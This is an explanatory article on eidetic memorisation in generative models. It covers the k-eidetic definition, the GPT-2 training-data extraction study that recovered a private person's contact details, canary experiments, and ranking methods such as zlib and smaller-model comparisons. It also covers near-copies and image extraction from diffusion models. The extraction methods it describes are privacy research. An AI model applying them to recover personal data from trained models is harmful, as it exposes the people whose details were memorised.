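# Eidetic memorisation in generative models: rare strings, repeated text and what counts as harmful extraction

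## How generative models come to repeat their training data

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of existing material to produce text, images or other material. Most of its output is new, but some matches the training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Eidetic memorisation is the narrower case in which very few of the training documents contained the reproduced words, as with a private person's phone number that appeared on one web page, but not a software licence that appears on thousands. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, after recovering hundreds of passages from GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had released in 2019. Whether rarity separates harmful copying from harmless copying is disputed, especially for famous books under copyright.

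### From probabilities to text

GPT-2 is a language model, which means that it assigns a probability to any sequence of text. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Frequent words tend to have their own token, while a rare string such as a serial number is split into several short ones. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. After "Mary had a little", a model might give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, although "the" is a very common word, because the sentence needs a noun there.

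The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise this product for the texts in the training data. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. In practice, training minimises the loss, the negative logarithm of the product. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it assigns 0.01 adds about 4.6.

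Much of the reduction in loss during training comes from learning regularities that many texts share, such as spelling and grammar. But memorising a passage also lowers the loss on it, and the training objective does not favour learning regularities over memorising. Carlini and colleagues point out that the "optimal" solution would be to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set.

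Decoding is the process of choosing a token using the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The prompt is the text that a user supplies for the model to continue. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt yields the same continuation. Random sampling draws the next token in proportion to its probability. Common variants draw only from the most likely tokens. One keeps a fixed number of them, such as the top 40. Another, nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens, up to the point where their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus* (2024) examines nucleus sampling as a possible way to reduce memorised output.

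The decoding method considerably affects how much a model copies. Suppose a model gives each of the next 100 tokens of a passage a probability of 0.99. Greedy decoding reproduces all 100, but a single random sample does so only about 37 per cent of the time, since 0.99^100 is roughly 0.37. GPT-2's developers saw a similar effect with the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in the training data. Given the first sentence and a half, the model reproduced the speech under greedy decoding. Under unrestricted sampling, it copied for a while but typically departed from the text within 100 to 200 tokens.

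Models can still repeat training data when their output is sampled at random. A person can draw many samples from the same prompt, and some of them may follow a memorised passage that greedy decoding misses because it picks a different early token. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, survey several experiments in which random decoding produced more memorised text than greedy decoding did, in one case nearly twice as much.

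### Many copies of some texts, one copy of others

OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using only links with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. After cleaning, the dataset contained slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. Each whole page was one training example.

Some strings occur thousands of times in training data, such as the MIT licence, a short notice that programmers attach to software to let others reuse it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues describe repeated training text as familiar phrases, public knowledge and text built from templates. The format of a document can also cause repetition. If someone types a link into an email and every reply quotes the earlier messages, an archive of the exchange contains the link dozens of times. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues recovered from GPT-2 the usernames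 of six people in an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, reduces this unevenness but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, but checking whole documents misses a licence repeated at the foot of thousands of otherwise different pages, or a link repeated within a single page. Finer methods look for repeated passages and near-duplicates. In one comparison that Xiong and colleagues report, models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on the cleaned data.

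### Overfitting, memorisation and extraction

Overfitting, memorisation and extraction are easily confused in discussions of copying. Overfitting is a property of a model as a whole. To test for it, developers keep some texts back from training and compare the model's average loss on them with its average loss on the training texts. If the training loss is much lower, the model has overfitted, meaning that it has adapted to its particular training texts in ways that make it worse at predicting text in general. Memorisation concerns a single passage, to which the model gives an unusually high probability because the passage was in the training data. Extraction happens when a person enters a prompt and the model outputs the passage.

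A model can have memorised a string that a given prompt does not extract. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "3.14159", greedy decoding produced the first 25 digits of pi correctly. With the prompt "pi is 3.14159", it produced the first 799. The model's parameters were the same both times, so the first prompt had extracted only part of what the model had memorised.

A model can also produce text that matches its training data without having memorised it. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab gave Pythia, an openly released language model, a prompt made up of abbreviations for liver enzymes. The model continued it with the correct chemical names, in a sequence that occurs only once in the training data. A version of the model saved before training had reached that sequence produced the same words. A model with enough general knowledge of medical abbreviations could fill them in.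 When text is predictable, a match between output and training data may therefore be only weak evidence of memorisation.

### The belief that large models would copy almost nothing

Around 2020, researchers usually inferred that a model that did not overfit would not copy its training data. They were right that large models were not overfitting. Developers trained these models on so much text that they went over it only a few times, in some cases once. GPT-2's training went over its data about 12 times, and even then the training loss ended only about 10 per cent below the test loss. Radford and colleagues concluded that their models still *under*fitted the data, because further training kept improving the results on held-out pages. They also measured what share of the eight-word runs in GPT-2's output occurred somewhere in the training set. By this measure the model repeated existing text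 less than human writers did, with a share under 1 per cent for most samples, compared with a median of 2.6 per cent for real articles kept out of training.

Carlini and colleagues call the conclusion drawn from such facts the prevailing wisdom. They cite the *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a submission to the US patent office by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, dated 10 January 2020. The group argued that where a system learns from a large number of copyrighted works, the copying of any given work "is likely to be, at most, de minimis", a legal term for too little to matter. It accepted that a simple system trained on an extremely small set of works might reproduce one of them, but thought this far less likely for realistic systems, such as a website running GPT-2.

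One legal submission is weak evidence of what a whole field believed. Its reasoning is understandable, but it fails because overfitting is a difference between averages, the average loss on training data and on unseen data. If a model has an average loss of 3 per token on 8 million training pages of equal length, and then memorises 800 of them so completely that their loss is zero, the average training loss falls by 3 × 800 ÷ 8,000,000, or 0.0003. That is a hundredth of one per cent, which no developer would notice. A gap of 10 per cent, the size of GPT-2's, would even be compatible with perfect memorisation of one page in ten and none of the others. Nobody suggests that this happened, but the average cannot rule it out. The measurement of eight-word runs has the same weakness, since low overlap in a typical sample does not rule out a rare sample that is one long quotation.

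### Planted secrets

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues had earlier studied what they called unintended memorisation, where a trained model may reveal training data that is irrelevant to its task and does not improve its accuracy. For example, a model that completes sentences benefits from learning grammar, but it could do its job equally well without learning a stranger's social security number.

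To test for this, the researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. With about 600,000 parameters, the model was too small to memorise the news articles. They stopped training when the loss on held-out text reached its minimum, before overfitting began. When they entered the opening words of the sentence and the first three digits of the number, greedy decoding produced the remaining six.

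To measure memorisation more systematically, the researchers planted random strings, which they called canaries, in the training data. One read "The random number is 281265017". No general skill could help a model predict random digits, which removes the ambiguity of the liver enzyme example. The researchers then ranked the planted number against all one billion numbers of the same length by the probability the model gave each, and used the rank to calculate a score called exposure. The planted number came first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by a single digit. Although the model had memorised the number, greedy decoding from "The random number is" alone would not have extracted it, because the most probable next digit was 0.

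The timing of memorisation is the most direct evidence against attributing it to overfitting. In a run on a small part of the news data, the loss on test text reached its lowest point after 10 passes and then began to rise, the standard sign of overfitting. The canary's exposure peaked at that point and then fell, so the model had memorised the number while it was still getting better at text in general.

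These experiments used small models and artificial secrets. When the researchers planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email, they found no measurable memorisation of a canary that made up one in a billion sequences. The experiments therefore left open whether a large model would memorise rare strings that occurred naturally on the web.

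### One man's phone number and the MIT licence

In their GPT-2 study of December 2020, Carlini and colleagues began with a simple search. They had the model generate 200,000 samples from an empty prompt and inspected those to which it gave the highest probability. These included the full text of the MIT licence, the user guidelines of a video streaming site and the Twitter handles of some well-known people. All of this text had probably occurred many times in the training data.

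They then refined the search, varying the prompts and looking for samples to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a smaller model or a file-compression program would suggest. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorised, and 16 of these contained contact details of private individuals. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known case, that of a man they call Peter W., in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, a popular account of the work. Given a short snippet of web text, GPT-2 produced his correct work address, email address, phone number and fax number. Only a few documents on the internet contained these details, which he had put online as the contact for a software project.

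The licence and the phone number are both verbatim copies, so they count equally in a tally of copied passages. But the licence is a public text that its users want others to reproduce, and few people would object to a model that can recite it. The researchers borrowed a term from psychology for cases like the phone number. They define eidetic memory, more commonly known as photographic memory, as the ability to recall information after seeing it only once. The analogy is loose, because GPT-2 was trained on every page about 12 times, even when the dataset held only one copy of it. "Eidetic" here means that only a small number of documents contain the string.

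## The definition of k-eidetic memorisation

A language model needs to memorise some things to work. It has to learn how each word is spelled, and GPT-2 continues "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct postcode for the city. Carlini and colleagues accept that this is memorisation "in some abstract form", but they wanted a definition limited to cases that a developer would not intend. Under their definition, a string counts only if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in no more than a set number of training documents.

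### Extractable strings

The test borrows loosely from the theory of interactive proofs, where a party counts as knowing a secret if someone can extract the secret by interacting with it. A string s is extractable from a model f if there exists a prompt c such that

s = arg max f(s′ | c), over all strings s′ of length N

N is the length of s, and f(s′ | c) is the probability the model gives to s′ as the continuation of c. "Arg max" means the string with the highest probability. So s is extractable if some prompt c makes it the model's most likely continuation of length N. In *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, Neel and Chang (2023) give the example of an email address, "alice@wonderland.com", which is extractable if the prompt "Their email address is" makes it the most probable output.

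Because the definition uses the words "there exists", a string is extractable if even one prompt produces it, however unlikely anyone is to type that prompt. In an experiment reported in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model reproduced a whole sequence of Japanese words, one of 260,000 training samples, after a prompt of a single token. Strings that come out only after a long, exact passage are extractable too.

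The same words make it practically impossible to show that a string cannot be extracted. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, so a thousand failed attempts prove very little. Researchers therefore cannot show that their list of extracted strings is complete.

"The most likely continuation" raises a similar difficulty, since nobody can compare the probabilities of 10⁴⁷ continuations either. Carlini and colleagues therefore allow a substitute that reflects how people generate text in practice, such as greedy decoding. The substitute can miss the most likely string. Suppose that after "My number is" a model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 0 a probability of 0.4. The model has memorised a number that begins with 0, and after the 0 it gives the remaining digits a combined probability of 0.9, so the whole number has a probability of 0.4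 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the most likely continuation after 5 has a probability of 0.1, the most likely number beginning with 5 has a probability of only 0.06. Greedy decoding still picks the 5, so it never produces the memorised number, even though that number is the most likely string.

Beam search reduces this problem by tracking several candidate continuations at once. Given the prompt "3.14159", greedy decoding produced 25 correct digits of pi, while a method similar to beam search produced 500.

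The clause is also strict, because a string that is only the second most likely output does not count. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, raise this objection to a later test that also uses only the top output, and the objection applies here too. If one continuation has a probability of 0.4 and a person's address has 0.3, the address does not count with that prompt, yet a user who draws ten random samples will probably see it about three times.

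### At most k training examples

The second definition adds the limit. A string s is k-eidetic memorised by a model f, for k ≥ 1, if s is extractable from f and

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

X is the training data, x is a single training example, and s ⊆ x means that x contains the string s. The vertical bars give the number of examples that contain s, so the condition is that at most k training examples contain it. A web page in GPT-2's data counts once however often it repeats the string. Ishihara (2023), in *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, instead describes the string as appearing "at most k times in the training set", which would also count repeats within an example.

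Neel and Chang explain that the limit exists because extractability alone does not distinguish rare sequences from common ones, and a sequence that appears many times in the training data is unlikely to be private.

A corpus of ten invented web pages shows how the count works. Pages 1 to 6 each present a piece of software and carry the same licence. Page 6 also gives the private phone number of the programmer, Rosa Lind. Pages 7, 8 and 9 belong to a hotel, a restaurant and a courier in the same city, and all contain its postcode. Page 10 is a cake recipe. In this example, a model trained on these pages will produce the licence, the postcode and the phone number when given suitable prompts.

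| String | Pages that contain it | Document count | 1-eidetic? | 3-eidetic? | 5-eidetic? | 6-eidetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 6 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Postcode | 7, 8, 9 | 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Licence | 1 to 6 | 6 | no | no | no | yes |

Since k is an upper bound, a string that is 1-eidetic memorised is also 5-eidetic memorised. A string described as 5-eidetic memorised may therefore have appeared in anywhere from one to five documents. The smallest k that satisfies the definition is more informative, and for each of these strings it equals the number of documents containing the string. Researchers who describe a string as "k = 1" normally mean this smallest value.

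The document count describes the training data, not the model. If no prompt could bring out Lind's phone number, the model would not have k-eidetic memorised it for any k, even though only one page contains it. Researchers sometimes use the label more loosely. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) adopts the definition unchanged, then calls its test passages 1-eidetic because each occurs once in the training data. The experiment prompts a model with the first half of each passage to get the second half, and until the model produces it, nobody has shown that it memorised the passage.

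*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) adapts the definition to image generators by replacing exact containment with similarity. An extracted image is k-eidetically memorised if at most k training images lie within a set distance of it.

### A spectrum with no harmful value of k

Carlini and colleagues describe a spectrum of memorisation, with no set value of k below which it becomes harmful. Memorisation with a smaller k is more likely to be unintended and potentially harmful. The spectrum runs from the spelling of a common word, which is harmless to memorise, to a private person's name and phone number, which are worrying. A city's postcode could fall at different points, depending on how many training documents mention the city. The researchers also consider an attack stronger if it extracts more strings, longer strings, or strings with a lower k.

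Neel and Chang's survey describes the severity of the harm as "directly tied" to the number of appearances. The original wording is more cautious, and I think the way k behaves justifies that caution.

The value of k is an absolute number, not a share of the data. Five pages are half of the toy corpus but less than one in a million of GPT-2's 8 million documents. k also depends on what the developers happened to collect. The researchers extracted a random identifier from GPT-2 that a Google search found on three web pages, only one of which was in the training data. If OpenAI had collected all three, the smallest valid k would have been 3, even though the identifier would have been just as distinctive.

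The definition also leaves out length, although Carlini and colleagues note that at any given k, memorising a longer string is intuitively more harmful. This keeps the measure to a single number. Including length would require weighing it against k, for instance to compare a phone number found on one page with a page-long passage of prose found on five, and the phone number may well be more sensitive. The measured length also depends on when the researchers stop the model. They cut their GPT-2 samples off at 256 tokens, but when they let the model continue from one piece of source code, it produced 1,450 lines of the original file verbatim.

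Length still affects k indirectly. Every page that contains a long string also contains all of its parts, so a part can never have a lower document count than the whole. Suppose the licence on page 6 of the toy corpus opens with the line "Copyright 2016 Rosa Lind". The licence has a document count of 1 with that line and 6 without it.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines outputs that Comma, a language model trained on the Common Pile dataset, generated without a prompt. Of these outputs, 1,767 contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens. The first 50 tokens of the longest run occurred exactly once in the training data in 18 per cent of these cases, while the whole run occurred exactly once in 50 per cent. These figures count occurrences rather than documents, but the same problem arises when counting documents. The share of copying that looks rare depends on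 which string is counted, so a value of k means little unless the researcher states which string it refers to.

### What the GPT-2 study counted

To look for memorised strings in GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples in three sets of 200,000. For one set they used an empty prompt. For another they chose the first 20 tokens much more randomly than usual, to vary how the samples began. For the last they used prompts of five to ten tokens from web pages they collected separately from OpenAI's data.

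They ranked each set by six different scores, which gave 18 rankings, and picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each. The selection favoured high ranks, with about half the samples coming from the top 250, and skipped samples that largely repeated one already chosen. One of four authors then searched the web for each of the 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. This confirmed 604 distinct memorised samples, about a third of the candidates. The researchers sorted them by hand:

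| Category | Samples |
|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Licences, terms of use, copyright notices | 54 |
| Lists of named items, such as games or countries | 54 |
| Forum or wiki entries | 53 |
| Valid web addresses | 50 |
| Named individuals, outside news | 46 |
| Promotional content | 45 |
| Random-looking strings, such as identifiers | 35 |
| Contact details | 32 |
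| Source code | 31 |
| Software configuration files | 30 |
| Passages from religious texts | 25 |
| Usernames not linked to a real name | 15 |
| Tweets and quotes by Donald Trump | 12 |
| Text from web forms | 11 |
| Technology news | 11 |
| Lists of numbers | 10 |

The rows add up to 702 because some samples belong to more than one category. Named individuals and contact details together account for 78 entries, which matches the figure of about 13 per cent that Wallace and colleagues give. Some of those contact details belong to businesses.

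The total of 604 includes memorised text at every value of k, not just rare strings, and the researchers obtained exact counts from OpenAI for only some of the samples. It amounts to 0.1 per cent of the 600,000 samples, but the researchers inspected only 1,800 of them, so it doesn't measure how much GPT-2 memorised in all. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, calls the result a loose lower bound.

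The clearest cases of low k are random strings. The identifier that Google found on three pages is a UUID, a code of 32 hexadecimal digits that software generates at random to label a record. More than 10³⁶ such codes are possible, so GPT-2 could not have produced the right one through general knowledge. The researchers list nine more random strings, between 10 and 87 characters long. Each comes from a single training document, but appears at least ten times within it.

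These findings do not fully match the formal definition, because the researchers drew their samples at random, and a random sample need not be the most likely continuation of its prompt. None of the 273 memorised samples found with web prompts came out reliably when the researchers entered the same prompt again. Nearly all came out with high probability when they entered the full text that preceded the memorised passage. The strings were therefore extractable, or close to it, but usually with a different prompt from the one that first produced them.

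### Why the model's confidence finds common text

The simplest of the six scores is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a low value means the model assigns the text a high probability. Ranking the samples from the empty prompt by perplexity worked badly. Only 9 of the 100 candidates contained memorised text, and the ranking favoured text with many copies in the training data, as in the researchers' first search.

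A model can assign a high probability to a text for several reasons. The MIT licence was highly predictable because the model had been trained on thousands of copies, and several hundred of the 200,000 samples were duplicates of a single set of website guidelines. Other samples, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated many times, were easy to predict without having memorised a particular source. The model may give a phone number from a few pages a far higher probability than chance would suggest, but still a lower one than it gives these texts.

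To fix this, the researchers looked for samples on which GPT-2 was unexpectedly confident by some other standard. Carlini (2020) explains in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* that if one model is confident about a sequence and an equally accurate model is not, the first has probably memorised it. A model trained on entirely different data would work for this comparison. The researchers instead used two smaller versions of GPT-2, trained on the same pages, because they expected small models to have less capacity to memorise rare strings.

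The figures are invented to illustrate the effect. The score is the large model's average loss per token divided by the small model's, and a low score suggests rare memorised text.

| Text | Large model's loss | Small model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you", repeated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Software licence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Page with a phone number | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Ranked by the large model's loss alone, the phone number comes last. Ranked by the score, it comes first.

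The researchers also compared GPT-2's confidence with the size of each sample after compression by zlib, a standard program that shortens a file by exploiting repetition within it. Zlib greatly shrinks repetitive text such as "I love you, I love you", so the comparison identifies it as trivial. But zlib has no record of which texts are common on the web, and it compresses the MIT licence about as well as any other legal prose, so GPT-2's confidence in the licence still looks surprisingly high.

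The results fit this explanation. Zlib was the most accurate score, with 67 memorised samples out of 100 for web prompts, compared with 58 for the score that used the smallest GPT-2. But zlib mostly found headlines, licences and repeated forum text. It found only one random-looking string, while the scores that used the two smaller models found 13 and 10. An attack that finds the most memorised text may therefore be poor at finding text with a low k, and a success rate that ignores k would hide the difference.

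### The "repeat after me" problem

In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues point out a flaw in their own definition. Many language models will correctly repeat a sentence when it follows the prompt "Repeat the following sentence:". The sentence is then the most likely continuation of a prompt, so it counts as extractable, and any string can be extracted the same way. Limiting k does not fix this. If the prompt contains a phone number from a single training page, the number satisfies both definitions at k = 1, even if the model learned nothing from that page.

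Banning prompts that contain the string would not solve this, because a user could enter it in capitals and ask for it in lower case. The researchers instead used only short prompts. In their main search, the prompts had at most ten tokens and the samples had 256, so no prompt could have contained the whole output. That works for long passages, but a phone number can fit into a prompt of ten tokens. The restriction also appears only in the footnote, not in either formula.

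Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, call short prompts a workaround rather than a robust fix. To measure the problem, they took a version of OLMo 2, an open language model, that had been trained to follow instructions and asked it to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 entries that postdate that data. It did so exactly for 70.1 per cent of the training entries and 70.6 per cent of the later ones, so success at this task is not evidence of memorisation.

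Short prompts also miss text that a longer prompt would bring out. In their 2022 follow-up, Carlini and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model on passages from its training data, with repeated passages deliberately over-represented. The model completed 33 per cent of them from 50-token prompts and 65 per cent from 450-token prompts. They allowed long prompts but required each one to be the text that precedes the string in the training data. This rules out adding an instruction to repeat the string. They still consider k-eidetic memorisation a useful definition for text that a model produces unprompted.

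Schwarzschild and colleagues propose a different restriction, counting a training string as memorised only if a prompt shorter than the string produces it. An instruction to repeat a string is always longer than the string, so it doesn't count. They use a search program to find the shortest prompt that works, which is often a meaningless jumble of tokens. They acknowledge that the rule has exceptions, such as "count from 1 to 1000", which is much shorter than the output it produces.

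Cooper and colleagues found a more troubling case when they ran the same kind of search on Llama 2, a model released in 2023. They found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026. The model cannot have memorised the remark, and the prompt reused several of the remark's words. Their condition for success was looser than the original, since it required an average probability of 0.9 per token instead of an exact greedy match. At that threshold, a random sample would reproduce all 23 tokens only about 9 per cent of the time. Still, the result shows that a short prompt can supply much of its target, which is why Cooper and colleagues prefer to run the same procedure on comparable text that the model has never seen.

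## What counts as one appearance

To find k, a researcher has to decide what counts as one appearance of a string. Carlini and colleagues counted the web pages that contained an exact match. Other reasonable choices can change whether a string counts as rare or common.

### Documents and occurrences

A string's document count can be far lower than its occurrence count, which includes repeats within a document. Carlini and colleagues recovered nine random strings from GPT-2 that each appear in only one training document but occur between 10 and 311 times in it. GPT-2 made about 12 passes through the data, so it was trained on the least repeated string about 120 times and the most repeated one more than 3,700 times.

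The document count roughly indicates how widely people have shared a string, which matters for privacy. The occurrence count better indicates how often the model was trained to predict it. If one page repeats a private link 300 times, the link is no more public than if it appeared there once, but the model has had far more chances to memorise it.

The document count can mislead even as a guide to sharing. If forty websites automatically copy one leaked customer list, every phone number on it has a document count of 40, although only one person leaked the list.

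The document count also depends on what the developer treats as one training example. A company that trains a model on its email, for example, could use single messages, whole threads or each employee's entire mailbox. If 30 messages in one thread quote the same password, the password's document count is 30 when each message is an example and 1 when each thread is. Both counts are correct, so a value of k needs to be given with the unit it counts.

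### Longer strings have lower counts

A long passage of famous writing can appear in far fewer documents than a short string within it. Suppose a model reproduces a page from a recent novel, and the page includes a line that many people quote. The counts in this example are invented.

| Text that the researcher looks up | Tokens | Training pages that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The famous line | 12 | 4,000 |
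| The paragraph around it, which reviewers quote | 120 | 60 |
| The whole page of the novel | 500 | 1 |

Only one training page has the full text, and it is an unauthorised copy of the book. For the same output, a researcher who looks up the line gets a smallest k of 4,000, and one who looks up the whole page gets 1. The lower value is more informative here because the model could have learned most of those 500 tokens only from that copy.

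But a long passage can have a count of 1 even when most of it is common, as with the licence headed by Rosa Lind's name. To find out how much of a passage is rare, a researcher could move a 50-token window along the output and count the matching documents at each position. Almost every window in the novel outside the quoted paragraph would have a count of 1, while in the licence only the windows that include the name would.

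A string that combines text from two sources can have a count of zero. Carlini and colleagues found GPT-2 samples that combined memorised text from unrelated documents. One was a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013, but it named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando as the killer. The researchers do not class such combinations as k-eidetic memorisation, because the pieces never occur in the same document, but they still regard the result as a privacy violation.

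### Near-copies

An exact search misses a passage that differs by one word. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether such near-copies help a model memorise the original. They used a language model to write 100 sequences of 100 tokens each. For each sequence, they made nine variants by replacing some tokens, then inserted the original and its variants at random places in a public-domain book. They trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, for one pass over the 100 resulting books.

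To measure memorisation, they compared the originals with 100 similar sequences they had left out of the books. They scored each sequence by its loss under CroissantLLM relative to its loss under another model. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen planted sequence scored as more memorised than a randomly chosen unplanted one, where guessing would give 0.5.

The result was 0.59 with a single copy of each original and 0.90 with ten exact copies. With one original and nine variants that each had four replaced tokens, it was 0.87, so the near-copies raised the result almost as much as exact copies did. With 32 replaced tokens in each variant, it was still 0.68.

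Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) ran a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, which measured how much one altered copy adds to memorisation, counted in exact copies. They tested four small models from different developers. The figures for replaced tokens cover all four models, and the other figures are for GPT-Neo only.

| Change to a 100-token sequence | Exact copies that one altered copy is worth |
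|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Order reversed for 10 per cent of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

On this scale, one exact copy and nine near-copies, each with 10 tokens replaced, count as about seven exact copies. A researcher who searched only for exact matches would report a document count of 1.

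These experiments mostly measured a statistical trace of the sequence, which a model can contain without producing the text. Shilov and colleagues also checked whether the models would output something close to the original, and near-copies raised that risk to a similar degree. The models were all small and already trained when the researchers added the sequences, so the figures may differ for a large model trained from scratch.

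Near-copies are common in real training data. In the Pile, a dataset often used to study memorisation, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of duplicated sequences also had a near-copy with at most four replaced tokens. The 2026 study examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset from which the developers had already removed near-identical documents. The researchers chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. They estimated that each had a further 3,000 near-copies within 10 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens, a common cleaning method, would still leave an average of about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. Both studies selected text that was already repeated, so these figures do not measure how often a string with a single exact copy has near-copies.

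Counting near-copies along with exact ones would fix the undercount, but it would create a problem for privacy. Suppose 5,000 hospital letters of 100 tokens each are identical except for eight tokens that give the patient's name and diagnosis. If the researcher allows ten differences, each letter has a count of 5,000 and looks like common text. All the letters trained the model on the standard wording, but only one contained any given patient's name and diagnosis together. Shilov and colleagues found the same structure in a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share almost all their wording and differ in the name and a few details. For templates like these, a count that includes near-copies helps predict whether the model will memorise the wording, while an exact count of the details shows how rare they are.

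### The same fact in different words

String matching works best for facts that people write in only one way, such as a username. It works less well for phone numbers. If one page gives Rosa Lind's number as "555 0142", another as "555-0142" and a third as "5550142", each string has a document count of 1, although three pages reveal the number. String matching works even less well for facts that people express in sentences. Two hundred news articles could report a politician's illness without sharing a single sentence about it. Each sentence would then have a count of 1, and a model that repeated one would produce a rare string but reveal a widely reported fact.

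The paraphrase results suggest that rewordings matter little for whether a model memorises the exact text. GPT-4o's paraphrases contributed more to memorisation than Llama's, but they kept more of the original wording, sharing an average of 29 runs of four tokens with it, compared with 8 for Llama's. When Shilov and colleagues replaced ten tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones, the value of each near-copy rose only from 0.54 to 0.65. With fifteen plausible replacements, it was 0.52. In these models, memorisation depended mainly on shared words and only a little on shared meaning.

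A count that leaves out rewordings may therefore predict word-for-word copying reasonably well but be a poor measure of how public a fact is. It also misses cases where a model discloses information in new words. If a model learned about an illness from several private messages and described it in a new sentence, a search for strings copied from the training data would find nothing.

### Counting images by distance

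Two files of the same photograph can differ in nearly every pixel value after someone compresses or brightens one of them, so an exact count would be almost useless for images. The similarity test in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* uses a distance ℓ and a threshold δ. The distance between images a and b is

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values in each image. A training image x is extractable if an efficient procedure that does not receive x as input can use the model to produce an image x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ. The image is (k, ℓ, δ)-eidetically memorised if it is extractable and

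|{z ∈ X : ℓ(x, z) ≤ δ}| ≤ k

X is the training set and z is any image in it, so k is the maximum number of near-duplicates of x, counting x itself. The procedure does not receive x, which rules out the visual equivalent of asking a language model to repeat a sentence.

The distance averages over the whole picture, which causes the same problem as with the hospital letters. If every pixel value changes by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. If 1 per cent of the values change from black to white and the rest stay the same, the distance is also √0.01 = 0.1. The first change would be a slight brightening, while the second could replace a small face or a number plate.

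The researchers applied the definition to Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 160 million captioned images. Comparing all those images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they found near-duplicates using CLIP, a neural network that represents an image's content as a list of numbers. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical to one another, they treated that picture as probably memorised, since a model generating new pictures should give varied results.

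This procedure found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within a distance of 0.15. The researchers found more by eye, bringing the total to 109. They then compared the extracted images with the full training set, using a stricter threshold of 0.1, and found that most had at least 100 near-duplicates, though 100 images is still less than one in a million of the training set. The result shows that Stable Diffusion memorises some heavily duplicated images. It provides little evidence about rare ones, because the researchers had searched only for duplicated images.

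"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested rare images separately, choosing those whose CLIP embeddings were furthest from their nearest neighbours. It extracted none of the 10,000 it tried with Stable Diffusion, but three of the 500 it tried with Imagen, a larger model from Google. Each of the three was unique in the training data. The paper suggests that Imagen memorises more because it is larger and because Google trained it for longer on less data.

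No single threshold works for every kind of picture. The researchers also trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and compared a million generated images with the training set. At a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble one another without any copying. The researchers then counted a generated image as a match only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the 50 training images nearest to it. They found 1,280 memorised images this way, or 2.5 per cent of the dataset.

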